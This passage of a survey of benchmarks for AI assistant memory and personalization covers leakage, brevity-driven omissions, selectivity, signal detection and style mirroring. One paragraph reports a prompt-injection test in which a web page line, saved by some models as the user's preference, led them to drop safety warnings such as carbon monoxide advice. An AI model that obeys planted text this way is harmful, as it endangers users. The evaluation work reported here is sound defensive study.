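| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o had low leakage, but it also failed to make full use of the relevant facts in more than half of the useful-memory questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both measures, so a model can keep leakage low without ignoring the user. Across all 18 models, the two rates were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.38.

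The leakage rates are high partly because a model failed a question if any one of three replies leaked, whereas the useful-memory questions had only one reply each. A rate of 53 per cent therefore means that between 22 and 53 per cent of single replies leaked. The share would be 22 per cent if all questions were equally likely to cause a leak, and 53 per cent if some always did and the rest never did.

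The researchers also used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that made models fail. Replacing those facts with random ones from other questions cut failures by a factor of between 2 and 12, so models are more likely to leak a fact that seems linked to the question. In one pattern, called "parallel world", a model applies the user's own traits to somebody else, as in the plan for the festival-loving parents. The failure rate on these questions was 45.1 per cent.

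Filtering the facts before the model sees them reduces leakage but soon removes useful facts as well. When software passed on only facts that closely resembled the question, leakage failures fell from 50 per cent to none, but useful-memory failures rose from 20 to 97 per cent. When another language model chose the facts, leakage failures fell only from 50 to 31 per cent, but useful-memory failures rose only from 19 to 27 per cent. Hu and colleagues similarly found that the methods that most reduced over-correction often made models worse at recalling facts about the user. Researchers can examine this trade-off more closely with pairs of tests that change only the situation, as in *PairPref*.

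### What a short answer leaves out

Users can see irrelevant details in an answer but not missing ones. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured how often a stored preference for short answers removes information that a decision depends on.

Cahyono's benchmark has 100 everyday decisions on topics such as health, money and safety. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Each scenario has two or three critical items that the answer should include. Here they are a warning never to run the generator indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide, and advice to keep it away from doors and windows.

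Five inexpensive models answered every question twice under each condition. In the neutral condition, their memory contained only the facts of the scenario. In another condition, it also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

| Model | Neutral memory: critical item missing | Short answers stored: critical item missing | Short answers stored: missing without any sign |
|---|---|---|---|
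| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% |

*Shares of all answers.*

The stored line increased the rate of missing items about threefold or more in every model. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the answers with missing items gave no sign of the omission. On 20 questions that depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane, the line also led models to choose for the user without explaining the trade-off. Gemini did so in 38 per cent of answers and DeepSeek in 33 per cent, compared with at most 3 per cent for any model with neutral memory.

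Answers written with a stored note about the user were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length, so length explains most of the effect. Users who want short answers still needn't accept such omissions, because a short answer can contain what matters. Gemini's 23-word answer to the generator's owner included the instruction to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. Three of the models also left out more when the stored note only described the user as anxious and bad with numbers and contained no request.

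Sometimes the preference didn't come from the user. Cahyono asked the models to summarise a web page with a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time, and 93 per cent of Gemini's later answers and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's missed a critical item. When Gemini had this preference in memory, its whole reply about the generator was "Under an eave or awning." The line did not affect later answers from GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

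Cahyono tested two remedies on users whom the model's memory described as anxious and fond of short answers, and who also asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit important information and to say if details were left out. It mostly led the model to admit omissions rather than avoid them. Gemini's rate of undisclosed omissions fell from 54 to 5 per cent, but the share of its answers missing a critical item fell only from 68 to 58 per cent. The second remedy, having the model list the essential points before it saw the notes about the user, worked better and reduced that share to 44 per cent.

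The scoring is cautious because an item counted as missing only if two LLM judges both marked it missing. But the judges often disagreed about whether an answer had indicated that something was left out. Language models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, isn't an expert in these fields. It is also unclear how much harm the omissions do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, between 20 and 23 per cent of the plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in memory. This test may understate the harm, because a language model already has information about carbon monoxide that a worried person in a power cut may lack.

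### When the scope is unclear

All of these tests assume that somebody knows where a preference applies, but often nobody does. If the Venice user asks for a plan for their parents, the user may be going too, and a quiet lunch between the festival events would then be thoughtful. A grader who has decided that the preference belongs only to the user would mark the lunch as a mistake.

Annotators' disagreements give some idea of how common such cases are. In *OP-Bench*, they disagreed on 22.6 per cent of the questions that had passed the first round of review. In *PersistBench*, people rated the severity of leakage from 1 to 5, and their average agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement will have been about how bad a leak was rather than whether there was one.

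RPEval reports much higher initial agreement, at 91.86 per cent. When annotators rejected the label that a language model had proposed, the researchers showed them the model's reasons. The annotators then accepted the label in 4.37 per cent of cases. In 3.77 per cent somebody still disagreed, and the researchers discarded the question. Discarding these questions makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it means the benchmark can't show how models handle questions on which reasonable people differ. Even after this filtering, people matched only 86 per cent of the "ignore" labels. Feng and colleagues accept that "no perfectly objective standard exists".

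People may also be poor judges of what someone else would want. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators found it hard to assess replies on behalf of a user whose technical preferences they didn't share. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that the apparent value of personalization depended strongly on whether the evaluator knew the user. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people who used ChatGPT for software development and found no consensus among them on whether ChatGPT's personalization helped.

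This objection is strongest for borderline cases and for small differences between models. It does little to excuse a model that answers a question about HTTPS with a remark about cooking, or that uses 88 per cent of the preferences it should ignore. Graders could handle the remaining cases by adding a third verdict for replies that follow a reasonable reading and reporting those replies separately.

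### Asking the user

When it is unclear how widely a preference applies, the assistant can ask the user. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest this for future systems. *MAESTRO* has a rule that the assistant asks when several options remain and nothing the user has said distinguishes between them.

Questions take up the user's time, so whether to ask one depends on how likely a misreading is and how much trouble it would cause. If a wrong plan for Venice takes five minutes to fix and a question takes 30 seconds to answer, asking saves time on average only when the chance of a misreading is above 10 per cent. The assistant would have to ask about the parents' plan but not about the doge.

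Users also differ in how they feel about being asked questions. The invented users in *PrefIx* (2026) include some who want every question at once, some who want the assistant to get on with the job, and some who want to approve each step.

A test that rewards asking questions without penalising unnecessary ones would favour an assistant that asks about everything. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore treats asking too much as a fault, separate from using a preference where it doesn't belong. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a simulated user answers useful questions, but responds to irrelevant ones by stating no preference and telling the assistant to use its best judgement. Counting those responses would show how many questions were irrelevant.

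The assistant can also state its assumption instead of asking. It could plan the festival weekend and add, "I've assumed you won't be going with them." The user has to read one more sentence, but needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

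## Measuring missed and misplaced preferences together

A model can pass a test of lasting preferences by using the preference every time, and it can pass a test of over-correction by never using it. Suppose the Venice user's dislike of crowds should shape the replies to 100 requests but has no place in the replies to another 100, such as a plan for their festival-loving parents. Two models might behave like this:

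| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the preference where it fits | 95% | 60% |
| Uses it where it does not fit | 90% | 10% |
| Selectivity | 5 points | 50 points |

A test like PrefEval measures only the first row, so it would rank model A far above model B. Selectivity takes both rows into account:

selectivity = rate of use where the preference fits − rate of use where it does not

Model A treats the two sets of requests almost alike. It handles 105 of the 200 correctly, five more than it would by using the preference every time. Model B handles 150 correctly.

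Selectivity gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which won't suit every user. If the dislike of crowds fitted nine out of ten of the user's requests, model A would get 86.5 per cent of them right and model B only 63 per cent. Model A makes fewer mistakes overall whenever the preference fits more than about 70 per cent of requests. One kind of mistake can also be more serious than the other. Someone with a severe peanut allergy, for example, would probably accept a few needless warnings. Researchers should therefore report both rates alongside the difference.

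### Personal style in formal letters

*BenchPreS* measures both rates for preferences about writing. Each of its ten invented users has five such preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold text or the nickname "Rambo", stored among about 150 facts. The model writes letters for 39 formal occasions, such as applying for a loan or resolving a tax discrepancy, which gives 1,950 combinations of user, letter and preference. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited the letter. For example, bold text can suit a letter to the tax office, but jokes don't. The researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

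The judge only had to detect whether a letter showed the preference, which is a fairly simple task. It agreed with a person on 88.67 per cent of 300 cases.

| Model | Use where it fits | Use where it does not | Selectivity | Selectivity with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 34.9 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 26.5 | 44.2 |
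| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 2.2 | 72.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | 11.3 | – |

The first four models used fitting preferences at nearly the same rate but differed in how often they used preferences that didn't fit. A test that measured only the first rate would have found no real difference between them. Mistral 7B misused the fewest preferences, but only because it used few of any kind. All ten models tested could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting can't explain the results.

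The last column gives the results when the researchers told the models to include only preferences appropriate to the task. Gemini 3 Pro went from the least selective of the four larger models to the most selective, so it must have been able to tell which preferences suited a formal letter, but it didn't act on this by default. The standard prompt may be partly responsible, because it includes an instruction to consider the memories when responding. In Feng and colleagues' tests with RPEval, a similar instruction to be selective made replies worse, perhaps because the relevance of someone's eating habits is harder to judge than the conventions of a letter to a court.

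One weakness of the design is that the fitting and unfitting cases can involve different preferences. Every letter is formal, so a model might score well by always allowing bold text and never allowing jokes, without considering who will read the letter.

### The same preference in two situations

*PairPref* avoids this problem by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. One of its invented users likes food spicy enough to numb the mouth, and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user has the bowl to themselves, and in the second, they are sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the order only in the first situation.

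In the selection task, the model chooses among the same four replies in both situations. For the noodle place, they are:

- a hot pot at the highest heat with extra chillies, which follows the preference
- a medium-heat hot pot, which departs from the preference while acknowledging it
- a mild beef noodle soup, which departs from the preference without acknowledging it
- advice to check whether the restaurant is still delivering, which doesn't answer the question.

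In the writing task, the model has no options and answers in its own words.

GPT-5.5 wrote the material, which contains 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. The situations vary in eight ways, including the user's companions, time, money and physical state. The model being tested receives the preference along with 15 other memories, then the situation, up to five filler turns and the request. To remove pairs where the wording gave away the answer, the researchers had another model choose among the replies three times without seeing the preference or the situation. They dropped any pair for which that model chose the preference-following reply more than once.

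The researchers also calculated a stricter score than selectivity:

pair success = pairs with a right reply in both situations ÷ all scored pairs

In the selection task, the model must choose the reply that follows the preference when the preference fits, and one of the two replies that depart from it when it doesn't fit. In the writing task, the model must use the preference only when it fits, and both answers must also complete the request in a way that suits the situation.

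Pair success adds information because selectivity doesn't show how mistakes are distributed across pairs. If a model uses a preference in 75 per cent of fitting situations and 25 per cent of unfitting ones, its selectivity is 50 points. Its pair success would be 75 per cent if all its mistakes fell in the same pairs, but 50 per cent if they all fell in different ones.

| Model | Selection: selectivity | Selection: pair success | Writing: selectivity | Writing: pair success | Writing: preference used in both |
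|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 1.5 | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 6.8 | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 10.9 | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 3.3 | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 14.0 | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 10.7 | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 8.3 | 12.7% | 81.2% |
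| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 2.8 | 3.6% | 92.0% |

When choosing a reply, seven of the eight models had a selectivity of 51 to 65 points. When writing their own replies, all eight used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs, and their pair success was only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was the most selective model when choosing replies and the least selective when writing them. It chose correctly in both situations and wrote two answers that could be scored in 719 pairs, and in 641 of those it used the preference in both written answers.

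The models clearly used the preference because it was stored in memory. The researchers scored each written answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for its use of the preference. In situations where the preference did not fit, six models averaged between 65 and 84 per cent of the maximum, compared with a base rate of 7 to 16 per cent without the memories.

The same check makes the selection scores less impressive. Without the memories, five models still scored 28 to 37 points on selectivity, more than half their usual score. They could often choose correctly because the preference-following reply made more sense in one situation than in the other, whatever the user liked. For instance, a very spicy dish is a poor choice for anyone sharing a bowl with someone who has just reacted badly to the sauce.

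### How far to trust the written scores

The researchers excluded a pair from the writing results if either answer covered both possibilities, for example by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for eating with company. The exclusion seems reasonable, because the user has already described the situation and the model should be able to choose one answer. But if models hedge most often on difficult pairs, excluding those pairs makes the models look better.

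Exclusions and invalid outputs together removed between 6 per cent of the pairs (for Grok 4.6) and 18 per cent (for Qwen 3.8 Max). This can't have changed the overall result, because even if every excluded pair had been a success, no model's pair success would have reached 30 per cent.

The judge is a bigger concern. A single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded every written answer, including those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model from the same family. When grading whether an answer used a preference, it received the preference, the request and the answer, but not the situation. If a model recommended a mild soup for two with chilli oil on the side for the user, the judge might count this thoughtful compromise as using the preference and so fail the pair.

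Some of the failures are also debatable. In one pair, the user drinks only single-origin coffee poured by hand. They are at a market hall with just enough credit left for the self-serve urn, and they ask what to order. Claude Opus 5 chose the house drip coffee when given the four options. When it answered in its own words, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to a shop that pours to order. The judge decided that this second answer didn't suit the situation, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might disagree.

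Two people reviewed 200 of the pairs, after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. They agreed 99.25 per cent of the time on whether a preference applied. But where the preference was supposed to apply, both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5 per cent of pairs. All eight models chose that reply 71 to 79 per cent of the time, so they may have had little room to improve. Neither reviewer read any written answers, so there is no human check on the judge.

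*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, gives some idea of how reliable such judges are. It contains 403 scenarios, each with one reply that used the user's history properly and one with a known fault. Judges labelled each reply as right, under-using the history or over-using it. In the part of the test that people also completed, people recognised 94.4 per cent of the replies that under-used the history, and the best judge recognised 63.9 per cent. Judges labelled 26.6 per cent of such replies as over-use, the opposite fault.

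Tests of judges also need to measure both how many faults they catch and how many good replies they wrongly flag. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring rules, a judge that always answered "over-use" would recognise 67.7 per cent of all the faults, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 did, but it would also mark every good reply as faulty.

Detecting whether an answer uses a given preference is easier than this three-way task, so the figures for using the preference in both situations are probably more reliable than those for pair success. For pair success, the judge must also decide whether each answer suits its situation, which is closer to what the judges in *PersEvalBench* had difficulty with.

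### Sensitivity and response bias

*PairPref* also tested a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the situation. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-following reply in the selection task in 3.6 per cent of situations where the preference didn't fit, down from 11.5 per cent, and in 67.6 per cent of situations where it did, down from 76.4. Its selectivity hardly changed, from 64.9 to 64.0 points. The model had become less likely to follow preferences in both kinds of situation, but selectivity alone can't show whether it had become any better at telling them apart.

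Signal detection theory separates these two things. Psychologists first used it to study how well people detect faint signals such as quiet tones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in any child scoring 10 or more on a checklist. Lowering the threshold to 8 would correctly diagnose more children who have the disorder, but also misdiagnose more who don't. The psychologist would need a better checklist to both catch more cases and make fewer misdiagnoses.

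Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and it depends on the quality of the checklist. Response bias is the readiness to say yes, and it depends on the threshold. For an assistant, a hit (a correct yes) is using a preference where it fits, and a false alarm (a mistaken yes) is using it where it doesn't.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called *d*′ ("d-prime"), and a common measure of bias is *c*:

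*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1, 97.7 per cent into about 2 and 16 per cent into about −1. A negative *c* means a bias towards answering yes.

Three models could then have the same sensitivity but different biases. The middle row uses the figures from Stanislaw and Todorov's own illustration.

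| Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 | 62 |
| 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 48 |

Selectivity falls by 20 points from the first row to the last, although all three models can tell the cases apart equally well. Selectivity is hits minus false alarms, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this subtraction mixes sensitivity with bias. It still usefully describes what users experience, because someone whose parents get directions to a quiet island doesn't care whether the cause was poor judgement or too much readiness to apply a preference. But a developer needs to know the cause, since changing a threshold is much easier than teaching a model to make a distinction it can't make.

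By these formulas, the stricter prompt raised Claude Opus 5's *d*′ from about 1.9 to 2.3 and its *c* from about 0.2 to 0.7. The model seems to have become more cautious and slightly better at telling the situations apart, which its selectivity didn't show.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. Signal detection theory supposes that each case produces an internal score, like the checklist total, and that the answer is yes when the score passes a threshold. *d*′ is independent of bias only if the scores follow a bell curve for both kinds of case and the two curves are equally wide. Yes and no answers alone can't show whether the curves are equally wide.

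The area under the curve (AUC) avoids these assumptions when the scores themselves are available. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fitting case has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfitting one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the cases, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so it measures sensitivity independently of bias.

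### Deciding alone and deciding before an answer

Researchers who run a language model themselves can read its internal scores directly, whereas they have to infer a person's. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) uses these scores to investigate why models apply preferences that don't fit. It tests four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on cases from *BenchPreS* and RPEval.

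When asked only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model tested, correctly suppressed 84 per cent of the unfitting preferences from *BenchPreS*. When it had to label the preferences and then write the letter, it suppressed only 19 per cent. The share of fitting preferences it labelled correctly rose from 87 to 100 per cent. In signal detection terms, hits and false alarms rose together, which suggests a change in bias towards applying preferences.

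Most of the errors came from choosing the wrong label. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and ignored it.

Jang and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that a model asked to write no longer encodes which preferences fit. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. They trained the probes while a model was only labelling and tested them while it was preparing to write. In the middle and later layers, the probes separated fitting from unfitting preferences with an AUC of about 0.8 to 1.0. Shuffling the training labels lowered the AUC to about 0.5, so the probes weren't just memorising examples.

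The information was therefore still present, but the model didn't necessarily use it. When one of the models wrongly applied a preference, the probe often predicted with high confidence that the preference should be left out of the reply.

The researchers then measured how strongly each model leaned towards applying a preference at the moment it chose a label:

score = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

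They compared these scores under three prompts. One asked only for the labels. Another asked for the labels and then a fixed phrase, "Task completed." The third asked for the labels and then a personalised answer. The models never wrote the phrase or the answer during this test, so any difference came from the instruction alone. The change in bias is the average of two changes:

bias shift = ½ × (rise in the average score where preferences fit + rise where they do not)

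The instruction to write an answer raised the scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. The instruction to write the fixed phrase had little effect or lowered them, with shifts between −1.07 and +0.19. For Ministral 3 8B on *BenchPreS*, the instruction to write an answer raised the score by 3.03, which multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 20. A preference that had a 10 per cent chance of being applied would then have a chance of about 70 per cent.

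Jang and colleagues avoided *d*′ and *c* because the two sets of scores might not have equal spread. They could also read the scores directly, so they did not need to estimate sensitivity from hits and false alarms. For Ministral 3 8B, *d*′ would have been unusable anyway, because a hit rate of 100 per cent makes it infinite.

The researchers compared AUCs instead and concluded that sensitivity was preserved. This is mostly right, but the evidence doesn't rule out a small loss. The AUC fell in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 0.068. The researchers treated a fall as noise if it was within a margin calculated for that combination, and these margins were as large as 0.122. One fall, of 0.018, was just outside its margin of 0.017.

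If the problem is mainly bias, subtracting a constant from every score should help. The researchers estimated this constant on a fifth of the cases and subtracted it from the model's scores on the rest. Ministral 3 8B then suppressed 71 per cent of the unfitting *BenchPreS* preferences, up from 15 per cent on the same cases without the correction.

The effect on the written answers was sometimes much smaller. GPT-5.4 graded, on a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly the answers reflected preferences that did not fit. For the preferences stated outright in RPEval, the correction lowered this grade by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma 4 31B.

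Separating labelling from writing worked better on the formal letters. The researchers had the model label the preferences in one request, then gave it those labels in a second request to write the letter. Across the four models, the grade for unfitting preferences fell from 9.0–9.5 in ordinary writing to 1.1–3.3. The models used fitting preferences about as much as before, or more. A developer could use two requests with any model, whereas the subtraction requires the model's probabilities and a set of labelled cases to estimate the shift.

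None of these models is a leading assistant, and a model that writes an ordinary reply doesn't label the preferences first, so the bias shift may not explain why Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra choose well but write badly. It is still a plausible explanation, because the same gap appears in models of very different sizes. Another possible explanation is that the four options in *PairPref* remind the model that it can set the preference aside.

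### Finding out which mistake the assistant made

Selectivity measures whether the assistant applies a preference where it shouldn't, but not why the preference doesn't belong there. The preference may be out of date, or current but irrelevant. The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and ask about something the user has already settled. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes these cases by using wrong options that each represent a particular mistake.

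The benchmark has 25,006 turns from conversations with 250 invented users in five languages. At each turn, the user's preference is settled, uncertain or revised. The model chooses among four replies, two acceptable and two wrong, or writes its own.

To decide which replies were acceptable, the researchers had three people choose the reply they liked best in each of 500 conversations. They chose a reply that simply acted on the user's preference 90.4 per cent of the time when that preference was settled, but only 8.5 per cent of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, most of the other choices were split almost evenly among replies that asked an open question, checked whether the preference still held or offered several options.

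Four of the benchmark's seven types of mistake are most relevant here:

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Outdated | A user who has moved up from three-star hotels gets a plan priced for three stars |
| Over-applied | A user asks whether a courier delivers to homes, and the reply brings in their taste for hassle-free service |
| Over-assuming | A user asks about automating music on an Android phone, and the reply assumes they are leaving Spotify |
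| Over-asking | A user asks for little-known Polish indie music, and the assistant asks what kind of indie they like |

The other three types are missing the user's emotional need, using a style the user has rejected and failing to ask when something is unclear. People also sorted the models' written mistakes into the same seven types:

| Type of mistake | Share of wrong options | Written mistakes, settled preference | Written mistakes, uncertain preference | Written mistakes, revised preference |
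|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 21.9% | 0% | 10.7% | 29.9% |
| Over-applied | 2.5% | 31.2% | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Over-assuming | 28.2% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Over-asking | 32.3% | 21.4% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Failing to ask | 2.3% | 8.2% | 42.7% | 25.7% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly lower ones for some of the written mistakes. In both sets of figures, the most common mistake depends on the state of the preference. Models tend to overdo settled preferences, fail to ask about uncertain ones and keep following old ones after the user has revised them.

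The table also shows a weakness in the multiple-choice test. Over-applied replies make up only 2.5 per cent of the wrong options but 31.2 per cent of the written mistakes about settled preferences. A model could do well on the test and still have a serious problem with over-applying preferences.

As in *PairPref*, the eight models were better at choosing than at writing:

| State of the preference | Chose an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply |
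|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because two of the four options are acceptable, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Suppose a model either knows an acceptable reply or guesses at random. A score of 82.4 per cent then means it knew an acceptable reply 65 per cent of the time. By this estimate, the gap disappears for settled preferences and shrinks to about 28 points for uncertain ones and 19 for revised ones.

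Written replies often combine several approaches, such as acting on a preference and then asking about it. The researchers graded each reply by its main approach, which gave an average score of 37 per cent for uncertain preferences. The average would have been about 48 per cent if they had accepted any reply with at least one suitable approach, and about 3 per cent if they had required every approach to be suitable.

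A hedged reply, which offers several options without committing to one, can pass in this benchmark when the preference is uncertain or revised, but *PairPref* would exclude it. Both rules make sense, because this benchmark includes cases where the assistant lacks information, while *PairPref* supplies everything it needs.

When told which approach to use, the models followed it on 95 per cent of turns, so they could write suitable replies but usually didn't without that instruction. Worked examples mainly changed how cautious the models were, raising the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences and 3.5 for uncertain ones, but lowering it by 3.4 for settled ones.

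Training worked better. The researchers rewarded four small open models both for good replies and for an internal state that matched the approaches people preferred in each situation. This raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48 per cent to 65.5 per cent, while rewarding only the replies raised it to 55.5 per cent.

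## Telling adaptation from politeness and agreement

A reply can please a user without having adapted to them. Suppose the Venice user also wants an opinion on the speech for the cousin's wedding, and asks for blunt criticism with no praise. Four things could pass for adaptation in the reply:

| What passes for adaptation | Example | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment without obedience | "Understood, no sugar-coating! It's a lovely speech." | Delete the acknowledgment and grade the rest |
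| A pleasant default style | "The opening is warm. You could shorten the ending." | Ask the same question without the request |
| Mirroring of the user's wording | The user writes "Is it any good???" and the assistant replies "It's so good!!!" | Subtract how often the assistant uses exclamation marks anyway |
| Agreement with the user's opinions | The user thinks the joke about the groom's ex is the best part, and the assistant agrees | Have another user call the same joke the worst part |

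Testers can separate adaptation from politeness by deleting the acknowledgment, because a reply that follows the user's request will still follow it without the acknowledgment. PrefEval's inconsistency error covers the clearest failures, where a reply states the preference and then breaks it. Testers can also add an acknowledgment to replies that break the request, and if the scores rise, the judge is giving credit for the acknowledgment. Graders must first decide whether the request applies, because a reply can acknowledge a preference and rightly depart from it, as some in PairPref do.

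Comparing a behavior with its base rate controls for an assistant that is pleasant by default. Mirroring and agreement are harder to detect because they do depend on the user. For example, an assistant that copies a user's exclamation marks would still use them in a run where that user didn't ask for them, but might not in a run with a different user.

### Measuring accommodation

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of speaking, often without noticing, and psychologists call this accommodation. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, tested whether it also happens on Twitter. They measured it as

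accommodation = P(reply has the feature | the message it answers has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose an assistant uses exclamation marks in 72 per cent of its replies to messages that contain them, and in 70 per cent of all its replies to that user. Its accommodation score is only 2 percentage points, so nearly all of its use of exclamation marks is its default style. Someone who saw only the 72 per cent figure could mistake that style for strong mirroring. A negative score would mean that the assistant uses exclamation marks less often when the user uses them.

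The researchers calculated a separate score for each pair of people, because friends often write alike before either has replied. They looked at 14 kinds of words that have little to do with the topic, such as articles, prepositions and negations. In 215,000 conversations between 2,200 pairs, people accommodated on 13 of the 14. The exception was second-person pronouns such as "you", which refer to a different person when the other speaker uses them.

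The score depends on how often the user shows the feature. If a share *f* of the user's messages contain exclamation marks, the formula is equivalent to

accommodation = (1 − *f*) × (rate after messages with the feature − rate after messages without it)

If *f* is one half, the assistant in the example uses exclamation marks in 68 per cent of its replies to plain messages, a difference of 4 points. If *f* is nine tenths, it uses them in 52 per cent of those replies, a difference of 20 points. A score of 2 points can therefore correspond to a good deal of mirroring if the user nearly always writes the same way. Reporting the rates after both kinds of message is safer.

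The measure also covers only the next reply. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, applied it to dialogue from 617 films and found that characters accommodate each other too. When they skipped an utterance between the lines they compared, the effect always shrank, sometimes dramatically. The effect of a request should last much longer. If a user asks for exclamation marks at turn 2 and writes without any at turn 40, mirroring can't explain an exclamation mark in the assistant's next reply.

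### Do models mirror their users more than people do?

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open models take over one speaker's lines in existing dialogues. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations written for language learners. The researchers compared each new line with the line before it, and did the same for the human line it replaced and for a random line from the same collection. For length, the similarity between a line of *a* words and a reply of *b* words was

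similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

so a 40-word reply to a 60-word message scores 0.8. Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature.

| Feature | Models closer than a random line | Models closer than the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Reuse of the other speaker's words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Repeated names | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

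Models usually echoed the other speaker, often more than a person had at the same point in the conversation. Versions trained to act as assistants generally echoed less than versions trained only to continue text, but they repeated more names.

Some of this similarity comes from each model's own habits, which the measures don't subtract, rather than from accommodation. The largest Llama model without assistant training seemed to match people's use of quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") unusually closely. But Blevins and colleagues found that it used few quantifiers whether or not the previous line contained one. Most lines contain none, so a model that leaves them out will match most of the time.

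Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, avoided this problem by using the formula from the Twitter study. The data were real conversations from WildChat in eight languages, between people and the ChatGPT models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Two collections of conversations between people served as a comparison. The English results, in percentage points of accommodation, were:

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns | Negations |
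|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | 6.8 | 44.2 | 21.3 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | 3.5 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 3.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 |
| People in technical support chats | 2.0 to 2.2 | 10.3 to 10.4 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Function words are small grammatical words, including negations, that the earlier studies also counted. ChatGPT accommodated about twice as much as its users did on these words and three times as much on nouns. Users accommodated ChatGPT about as much as people accommodate each other. ChatGPT also accommodated more than its users did in the other seven languages.

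The noun score is weak evidence of mirrored style, because an answer about a recipe almost has to contain the word "recipe". Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns that have synonyms, but the topic must still explain part of the score. The function words are more convincing evidence. These models are old, so the figures don't show how much a leading assistant of late 2026 mirrors its users, but they are a reason to subtract mirroring before crediting any assistant with having learned a user's style.

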